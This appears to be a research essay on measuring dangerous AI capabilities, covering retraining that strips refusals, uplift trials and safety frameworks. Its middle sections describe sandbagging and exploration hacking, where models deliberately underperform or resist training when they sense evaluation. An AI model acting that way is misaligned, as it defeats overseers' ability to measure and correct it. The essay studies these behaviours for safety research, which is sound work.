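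Two of the biology tests show that retraining can remove a model's refusals without giving it a skill it lacks. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the original gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version passed the approximate expert baseline of 20%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the retrained model stayed below the expert baseline of 54%, even though the researchers had added training data aimed at this weakness.

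Retraining barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. The researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, but its score on a separate set of professional-level tasks rose by an amount within the margin of error and remained below o3's. On five simulated networks, neither model succeeded without hints. Retraining could not help by removing refusals, because the original model had never refused a hacking task. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in those skills.

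Other methods, including supervised training and choosing among several proposed actions, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional tasks. The estimate assumes that the success rate approaches 100% as attempts increase, so it could not have shown whether the rate levels off below that. Wallace and colleagues noted that hundreds of attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who had to stay unnoticed on a live system.

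OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

#### A peak without a price

Wallace and colleagues asked how far stronger elicitation could raise the model's scores and how easily someone could apply it after release. Their results address the first question much better than the second. They imagine an adversary with a budget of millions of dollars, but they don't say how much money or how many GPU hours their own training used, or compare scores at several budgets. They acknowledge that some models may be easier to retrain than others, a difference their evaluation scores do not capture.

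The missing figures could change how a reader interprets the risk, because the same peak performance is compatible with a low or a high cost. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. If refusals are as cheap to remove from gpt-oss as they were from Kimi K2.5, an attacker with a few thousand dollars might have obtained much of the improvement. Far fewer people could have obtained it if it required most of a million-dollar budget.

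The measured peak is also only a lower bound on the model's best possible performance, because the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools and did not try training the model on more biological texts. The comparison with other open-weight models may overstate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, since retraining those models too would probably have raised their scores. The researchers worked for the company that wanted to release the model, which is a reason for others to repeat the experiments.

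The results for gpt-oss don't cover newer open-weight models, which are much more capable. According to The Decoder, AISI did not tune GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro for its hacking tests and said the results might slightly understate the models' best performance. Those results show the best performance observed without retraining, and the Kimi K2.5 figures show how much it cost to remove refusals. Neither shows how capable a 2026 open-weight model could become after retraining for a dangerous task, or how much that retraining would cost.

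### What eight GPU hours can buy

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much a hacking agent could improve within a fixed budget of 8 GPU hours, worth less than $36. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and got no help from human experts or stronger models. It was tested on 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students and solved an average of 58% of them with one attempt each.

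The researchers could spend the budget on retraining the model or on using it differently:

| Method | What 8 GPU hours paid for |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts of up to 20 rounds each | 33 attempts per task |
| Repeated attempts of up to 50 rounds each | 5 attempts per task |
| Revising the prompt after each failure | 15 attempts per task |
| Retraining the model on its own successes | One retrained model and up to 3 further attempts per task |

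In each round, the agent takes an action and sees the result. The most effective method was to have the model revise its own prompt after each failure. This raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to at least 81%.

Most of the gain came from having more attempts, not from revising the prompts. The researchers' counts of failed tasks imply that ten attempts with revised prompts solved about 81% of tasks, while ten ordinary attempts solved about 80%, a difference of less than one task out of 36.

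The agent first tried 54 practice tasks, and the researchers then retrained it on its 33 successful runs. The whole process, including the final test, used 7.1 GPU hours. The retrained agent outperformed the original on the test tasks for every number of attempts they compared, so even a small amount of data from the agent's own runs helped. But retraining used most of the budget and improved performance less than repeated attempts did.

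Longer retraining had opposite effects on ease and peak. Training the model for ten passes through the data instead of five raised its single-attempt score on the practice tasks but lowered its scores over many attempts. The model had become more likely to repeat the same kind of solution, which helps on a first attempt but makes later attempts less useful. A tester who measured only one of these scores would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

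The best use of the budget also depends on whether the target allows repeated attempts. An attacker studying a program on their own computer can start again after every failure, but one guessing passwords on a live system may lock the account. Wei and colleagues therefore used the single-attempt score for targets that don't reset. Against these targets, an attacker has to retrain the agent or redesign its scaffold beforehand, or let the single attempt run longer.

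The price of $36 applies to easy tasks that the agent could already solve more than half the time. On two harder sets, the original agent failed about 94% and 97% of tasks in a single attempt, and the researchers did not report retraining results for them. Their study shows that a small budget can buy a large improvement on some tasks, but not that $36 can buy advanced hacking skill.

This also helps explain why gpt-oss improved so little at hacking despite OpenAI's far greater resources. Wallace and colleagues tested it on harder tasks and allowed twelve attempts at each, so their starting score already included much of the gain that Wei and colleagues got from repetition. The two studies' gains therefore aren't directly comparable.

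### Hard by one route and easy by another

A developer can make retraining harder by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the original model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, and for some of them filtered text related to possible biological threats out of the training data. Their stricter filter removed about 8% to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

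The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over roughly 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this retraining more than ten times as long as existing safeguards that developers add after the main training, which earlier researchers had usually undone within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, trains a model in a way that disrupts its internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

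The 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 GPU hours. This would cost about $150 at the hourly price Wei and colleagues used for slightly older processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They did not test longer training, so 10,000 steps is a lower bound on the effort needed.

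O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be a greater obstacle than the computing. The set of documents they used, along with related datasets and tests, had cost its creators more than $200,000 to build. They suggest that gathering good data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. An attacker who already had the data might therefore spend less than a hundredth as much as one who had to create it, even though both would train for the same number of steps.

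The filtered models were much easier to exploit by another route. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and put the questions to the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. Given the passage, the filtered models did well, because they had lost the knowledge but could still read and use it. Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths and weaknesses:

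| Safeguard | Retraining alone | Answer supplied in the prompt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered data | Resisted for 10,000 steps | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed much sooner | Resisted | Failed |
| Filtered data and circuit breaking | Resisted for 10,000 steps | Resisted | Failed |

A single rating for ease of elicitation would be misleading, because the filtered model is hard to elicit by retraining but easy for someone who has the right document. Testing each route separately can also make a model look safer than it is. As the last column shows, the model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted each attack alone but failed when the two were combined.

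Giving a filtered model the right passage is easy but may not be very dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could read it without the model. They also asked Claude to write questions that a non-expert with the passage could answer easily, so the result shows that a filtered model can use information it is given, but not that it could combine scattered facts into a workable plan.

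Partial filtering may achieve much less, since a model can probably learn most of a subject from half of the texts about it. OpenAI roughly halved the material from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and found no clear difference in biology after training both to comply.

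The protection also may not extend to other models. The filtered models were small, less capable than others of their size and had not been trained as chatbots, and they were tested on factual questions. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that retraining can get past data filtering in models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. Those models work differently from language models, so this doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, but it is a reason not to generalise from their result.

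### Abilities that retraining can miss

Retraining can uncover an ability that a model has but does not show. To study this, researchers build models with a known hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password. Supervised training on a small number of good examples was often enough to restore full performance without the password, even when the examples covered only part of the subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

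Later experiments also favoured retraining over prompting. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models. Those based on retraining were generally the most effective, according to a summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026). In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Prompting was unreliable, but training on a single correct example consistently restored the underperforming models' full performance. In these cases, a tester who used only prompts would have recorded a low peak, although reaching a much higher one took very little effort.

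Training on one example sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability. This is a problem for testers looking for deception. It matters less for measuring danger, because an attacker benefits from the higher performance whether the training revealed the ability or taught it.

Jang and colleagues showed how reinforcement learning can fail to reach a model's peak performance. It strengthens only behaviour that the model tries, so if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reward. Researchers call it *exploration hacking* when a model deliberately limits what it tries in order to influence the outcome of its training. Jang and colleagues built models that did this on coding and biology tests, then used reinforcement learning to try to recover the lost performance.

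Some of the models resisted retraining. One passed about 65% of coding tests under ordinary conditions but about 20% when given a sign that it was being evaluated, and reinforcement learning did not close the gap. In a biology experiment modelled on OpenAI's work with gpt-oss, the training rewarded correct answers, but a model's accuracy improved only in the ordinary setting and fell in the evaluation setting. Testers who saw only the evaluation results might have concluded that the model could do no better.

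Supervised training quickly recovered abilities that were hard to elicit by reinforcement learning. Ten steps raised the biology model's accuracy in the evaluation setting from 80% to 98%, and about 100 steps restored the most resistant coding model's ability. Other AI models monitoring their behaviour could also usually distinguish these models from ones that were simply less capable.

Jang and colleagues trained their models to resist, so the experiments show that exploration hacking is possible but not that existing models do it on their own. Some current leading models reasoned explicitly about holding back when given enough information about their training, but the study found no consistent tendency to act on such plans. There is no sign that gpt-oss held back in OpenAI's tests, where its biology scores rose substantially. But the flat hacking scores would be stronger evidence of a real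 limit if OpenAI had shown that the same training could recover a hidden hacking ability of known size.

Supervised training isn't always an option, because it requires good examples from a person or another model that can already do the task. Jang and colleagues had thousands of examples for the biology model, but they acknowledge that testers may have none for the dangerous abilities that concern them most. Testers would then have to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, which these models were able to resist.

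## Trials with human users

Retraining tests show what skilled testers can get a model to do. Many people who might misuse a model lack that skill, and a model's high score on a biology test doesn't show how much it would help them. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet. Researchers measure it with *uplift trials*, which resemble trials of new drugs.

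Researchers recruit a particular kind of participant, often novices, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use the internet but not AI, and the other group can use both. If participants chose their own group, the most able might all choose AI, and the researchers could mistake their ability for an effect of the models. The researchers also choose a *primary endpoint* in advance, which is the one outcome they will use to judge the result. A trial that measures many outcomes will probably show a difference in at least one of them by chance, so researchers who chose the endpoint afterwards could easily report a chance difference as an effect.

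Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. METR (2026) points out that these trials measure the combination of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it, so a low ratio can come from a weak model or from inexperienced users. An uplift trial fixes the user's skill, much as a token limit fixes compute, so it measures what that kind of user achieved rather than the model's peak performance.

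### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. Earlier trials were very small, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one at Anthropic with eight participants.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the tasks were deliberately disconnected. The primary endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and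 could try each task as often as they liked.

The 77 people in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, so AI produced no significant benefit on the primary endpoint. The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also completed the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

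Measuring only whether people complete a task misses partial progress, as it did for the hacking models that got partway through The Last Ones. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The researchers combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, although the model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This estimate uses much more of the data than the primary endpoint does, but it is less trustworthy because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results.

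### What nine completions can rule out

There were only nine completions in total, and two more in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had too few completions to detect a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

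The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large amount of help within eight weeks, but it can't show that they gave none. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups, by a standard calculation from the completion counts, is about −10 to +7 percentage points, well short of the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for. A fivefold increase is also outside the interval for the ratio of completion rates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

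Completing the core tasks would not enable someone to produce a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project.

### Novices at a computer

AI helped much more in a trial that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

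Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold with AI. Zhang and colleagues report that AI users were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The trial was also less strict than the laboratory trial, because only the 47 participants with programming experience were assigned a condition at random. The other ten alternated between using and not using AI in a fixed pattern.

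The researchers also tested the models without human users, a third condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for every uplift trial. If a model scores higher alone than with a novice, the novice did not use all of the model's capability. The table compares average scores on four of the tests.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
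| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, novices scored about half as high as the models did alone. They would have scored higher by copying a good model's answers. This comparison slightly overstates their mistake, because a novice can't know in advance which model will score highest.

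Humanity's Last Exam was the only test on which novices clearly beat the best model. However, a few participants found its questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The result is therefore weak evidence that novices added anything of their own.

Uplift depends on what the control group can use as well as on the model. Novices did no better with AI on a long virology problem, scoring 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Both groups had received the scientific paper describing the relevant method, so the control group already had the most useful information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models similarly did well once they had the right passage.

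### Why users get less than the model can give

Poor prompting is one possible reason. The heaviest user in the laboratory trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than AISI's standard limit of 2.5 million for a single hacking task. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Yet people who used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells. The interval for that comparison is wide, so heavier use may still have helped.

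*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and RAND studied the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Novices may therefore find newer models easier to elicit, even where an expert would see little change in peak performance.

Knowing more biology doesn't reliably make someone's prompts work better. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on specialised biology software, using prompts written to mimic increasingly knowledgeable users. More biological detail helped on some tasks but not on others, and on one task many models did worse with it. The added detail did not address the mistakes the agents were making. No human users took part, so the study did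 not test how a knowledgeable user would respond to an error.

A novice may also be unable to tell whether an answer is good. In the DNA task of the laboratory trial, the original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the main obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

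The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work.

The models' advice was often wrong, so unused capability does not explain all of this loss. An expert might have noticed the errors. A better model would not have made them, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most serious ones. In the computer-based trial, by contrast, novices often relied too little on models that were more accurate than they were. About 83% of those with AI tried to check its answers, but many lacked the judgement to do so. When they reported complete confidence in an answer,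 they scored only about 45% on average.

Physical skill is a separate obstacle. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed the DNA task, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show how to handle equipment in a way that text can't. But growing cells also takes physical skill, and more than half of the internet group managed it, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Novices can evidently learn some of this skill through practice, without an expert to teach them.

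Trials could separate these causes with two additions. Researchers could have an expert reword the novices' questions, then put both versions to the same model to measure how much the answers improve with better prompting. They could also give one group a plan that an expert had checked. Failures in that group would come mainly from a lack of physical skill, because its members would not need to find or recognise a good plan.

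### Novices and experts

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign in their laboratory trial that biology experience changed the benefit of AI, but they couldn't test this properly because they had excluded anyone with much experience.

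The few direct comparisons come from planning exercises. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, access to the model raised biology experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had AI with experts who did not. The novices scored higher on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% versus 31.0%) and on a virology test (27.7% versus 22.2%), but lower on the molecular biology test (25.3% versus 32.5%). AI can bring a novice up to an expert's usual level on some written problems. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the comparison does not show how well they would have done with AI.

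The uplift ratio can make help for experts look less important than it is. If AI raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous project from 1% to 4%, and an expert's from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 4 for the novice and 1.5 for the expert. But for every 100 people in each group who try, AI adds three successful novices and 20 successful experts. The total risk also depends on the size of each group, and far more novices than experts might try. A trial with novices shows how accessible a capability is, but the highest performance people can reach with a model will probably come from experts.

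### Whether uplift trials should be standard

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should run uplift trials routinely. Red-team exercises usually end when a model produces harmful content, so they don't show whether a person could use that content or could have found equally good help online. Developers' safety policies refer to the help that models give people, but developers measure that help in incompatible ways. Of the nine earlier tests that Vaccaro and colleagues list, four have no published figure for uplift, and only one has public data.

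They also propose a stricter standard of evidence, because missing a real danger is worse here than raising a false alarm, unlike in most research. A trial should have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety (their example is a fivefold uplift). Researchers who find no significant effect should also test whether any remaining effect is small enough to accept. The interval from the laboratory trial excludes a fivefold uplift but not a twofold one, so whether the result is reassuring depends on how much uplift is acceptable.

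The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a small trial. Beam's developer compared how well novices could plan the reconstruction of a virus with Beam and with another model, Kimi K3. The report acknowledges a small sample, an influential outlier and no statistically significant result, yet concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. A trial that small could easily miss a substantial effect. Comparing two models also can't show how much either helps novices beyond what the internet already offers.

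Larger trials are slow and expensive. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, six months after the last session, so the estimate of 1.42 applies to models that developers had already replaced.

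Vaccaro and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest predicting uplift from a new model's benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. There are too few comparable trials to fit such a formula reliably, and benchmark scores have so far been poor predictors of uplift. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but novices who could use it and other leading models did not complete significantly more of the laboratory work.

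METR instead proposes running large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks for each model released in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap, and METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. The internet group's success rate from an old trial also remains a useful baseline when the models change. However, METR's plan depends on developers being able to strengthen safeguards if a later trial finds a danger. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that once people have downloaded it, so a trial would have to finish before the release.

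## Current reporting practice, and the case for and against separate figures

Uplift trials state who the users were and how long they worked. Published results for models tested on their own often lack the equivalent details, and a reader who doesn't know how much effort the testers allowed can't tell a weak model from a small budget. McFadyen and colleagues looked for these details in developers' announcements and system cards (the reports that accompany new models), in leaderboards, and in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. They compiled 61 entries, each pairing one source with one benchmark, and counted how many left out each detail:

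| Detail | Entries that left it out |
|---|---|
| Token budget | 42 (69%) |
| Limit on the number of rounds | 57 (93%) |
| Time limit | 47 (77%) |
| Cost limit | 57 (93%) |
| Answers allowed per run | 28 (46%) |
| Independent runs per task | 34 (56%) |

Some of these gaps may be harmless. A source may give no cost limit because the testers set none. But a reader can't tell whether a test had no limit or an unstated one, and the two can produce very different scores.

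About half of the entries that give a token budget concern FrontierMath, and most of those come from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the entries for OpenAI's announcements and system cards gives one, although its paper introducing HealthBench does. On these benchmarks, independent testers seem to document their budgets better than developers do.

Only six entries concern a dangerous capability, and all six describe hacking tests by AISI. The two oldest, from 2024, have none of the details in the table. Three of the four from 2026 give a range of token budgets, such as 2.5 million to 50 million, and two of those also give a cost. AISI's reporting seems to have improved. But because all six entries come from the auditors' institute, they can't show how well developers document their own dangerous-capability tests.

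Academic papers have similar gaps. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the tests took place. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this reasoning on or off. Of the full papers on such models, 21.2% stated which setting the researchers had used. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

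The typical paper also tested models well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and used a model scored on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated test dates for the other papers inflate the overall figure, or researchers who state their dates also choose newer models.

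Several small omissions can add up to a large underestimate. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine choices about the model and its set-up each preserve 95% of the best possible performance, together they preserve only 63%, or 39% if each preserves 90%. They acknowledge that treating the losses as independent is a simplification, since a good scaffold can make up for a missing tool. Their audit doesn't cover dangerous-capability evaluations, but such an underestimate is more serious for a tester who wants to rule out a danger than for someone studying legal advice.

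### What developers' policies specify

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and managing catastrophic risks from their models. These frameworks have begun to have legal consequences. Companies can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU AI Office. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

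Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company justifies that its elicitation methods are comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. On this criterion, OpenAI scored 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75%; G42, Meta and Google DeepMind 50%; and Amazon 25%. The other five (xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere) scored zero.

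A company can score highly without specifying a budget. OpenAI earned its 90% by outlining several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that their tests should match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities. The scores reflect what companies have written, which may differ from what their testers do. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement.

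A company's capability thresholds determine when it must add safeguards. Such a threshold could specify the actor, the budget, the level of performance, or all three. The table shows which of these are specified in two definitions that Stelling and colleagues quote and in one from OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss.

| Definition | Actor | Budget | Level of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: goal of the safeguards for its ASL-3 safety level | Attackers with realistic access and resources | No amount given | Consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm |
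| OpenAI: High capability in biology | A novice | None | Meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI: a threshold for AI self-improvement | None | One-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 | An improvement as large as that from o1 to o3, sustained for several months |

Anthropic's definition comes closest to covering ease of elicitation. It mentions attackers' resources, whether they can get help consistently, and how much better that help is than other tools. But a tester would still have to decide whether "realistic" resources means $500 or $500,000. Anthropic published a third version of its policy in February 2026, so its current wording may differ. OpenAI's biology definition specifies a novice, but not how long the novice may work or how much computing they can buy. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold includes a time limit, but it concerns how fast a model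 speeds up research rather than how hard the model is to elicit.

Price can also be part of a definition. One cyber risk Stelling and colleagues list is the theft of a company's critical intellectual property for "significantly less than cost of services on black market". This definition expresses ease in money, and its threshold usefully changes with the price of human hackers. However, testers still have to decide how much cheaper the theft must be to count as "significantly less".

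If a threshold doesn't specify a budget, two competent teams can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that thresholds should be easy to measure, correspond closely to a threat, and let experts agree on whether a model has crossed them. They want disputes settled during the design of the evaluation, because disputes at the final assessment do more damage. Suppose the threshold is success on 20% of tasks, and a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. A team that used the smaller budget would find the model below the threshold and a team that used the larger one would find it above, although both followed the definition.

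Gekker and colleagues' example is more specific than most frameworks but has a similar gap. It concerns software developers at critical infrastructure who might attack it from the inside. The example threshold is that an AI system can write code that moves through the network and causes damage 10% of the time. This specifies the actor and the success rate but not the number of attempts. An insider who could make ten independent attempts without being caught would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Gekker and colleagues leave the number of runs and the limit on messages to the wider risk assessment, although they suggest limiting time or attempts to imitate an attacker's constraints.

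Developers specify even less about how well safeguards must work. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable safeguard thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of such a threshold. That threshold would also need an effort limit, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, will succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

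Few companies plan for elicitation to become cheaper. Stelling and colleagues checked whether each company's framework commits it to monitoring outside changes that affect risk, such as changes in attackers' abilities or in the cost of elicitation. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind scored 50%, and Meta scored 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

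Stelling and colleagues conclude that when commitments are vague, it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. A company could therefore promise to match attackers' elicitation efforts, test with a small budget, and plausibly claim to have kept its promise. A legal penalty for breaking the framework would then have little effect on how thoroughly the company tests.

### Results before and after safeguards

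The closest proposal to reporting ease and peak separately comes from FAR.AI. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls for companies to publish two kinds of result for each model. *Pre-mitigation* evaluations measure dangerous capabilities before the developer adds safeguards. *Post-mitigation* evaluations measure whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests, including when someone attacks its safeguards.

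Either result can mislead when reported without the other. A model may look safe only because it lacks dangerous knowledge, and in that case readers cannot tell from the test whether the same safeguards would hold on a more capable successor. If a company publishes only evidence of strong refusals, outsiders cannot estimate how much harm an attacker could do by getting past them.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind makes a similar division, using capability evaluations to show whether safeguards are necessary and red teaming to show whether they are sufficient. Capability evaluations can support an *inability* safety case, which is an argument that the model can't do enough harm to need safeguards. Once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a *control* safety case, which relies on measures that keep attackers from using those capabilities.

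Bowen and colleagues found that companies usually reported results either with safeguards or without them, but not both. In the publications they reviewed, OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, and published no results with safeguards. Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta stated, without giving details, that it had found no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. These models are now old, so the findings don't show what the companies publish today.

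To illustrate the proposal, the researchers tested four models on chemistry. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions harmless enough for the models to answer. They then turned those questions into realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Knowledge questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
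|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they describe as arbitrary. By those thresholds, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards, while o1 seemed safe to offer as an online service as long as nobody stole its weights. A knowledge test alone would have grouped o1 with GPT-4o, and a refusal test alone would have grouped it with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

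#### Why this is not the same as reporting ease

The result before safeguards is close to an observed peak. The result after safeguards depends partly on ease of elicitation, because a model that refuses most requests takes more effort to misuse than one that complies. But the two results don't measure how much effort an attacker would need to get from the second to the first.

Suppose two models each score 70% on a dangerous task without safeguards and 10% with them, but an expert needs one hour to get the first model back to 70% and 300 hours for the second. Both models would have the same pair of published scores, although far more people could misuse the first. Bowen and colleagues also want companies to report how robust their safeguards are against attack. If companies reported that robustness as the hours or money needed to reach a fixed level of performance, the proposal would cover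 how easily the safeguards can be bypassed.

Comparing a model's scores with and without safeguards would still miss obstacles that remain when the safeguards are removed. A hacking model that has no safeguards gets the same score both times, yet it might need 50 million tokens to complete an attack that another model completes with 500,000. A model may also answer every question but give advice that only a trained biologist can use.

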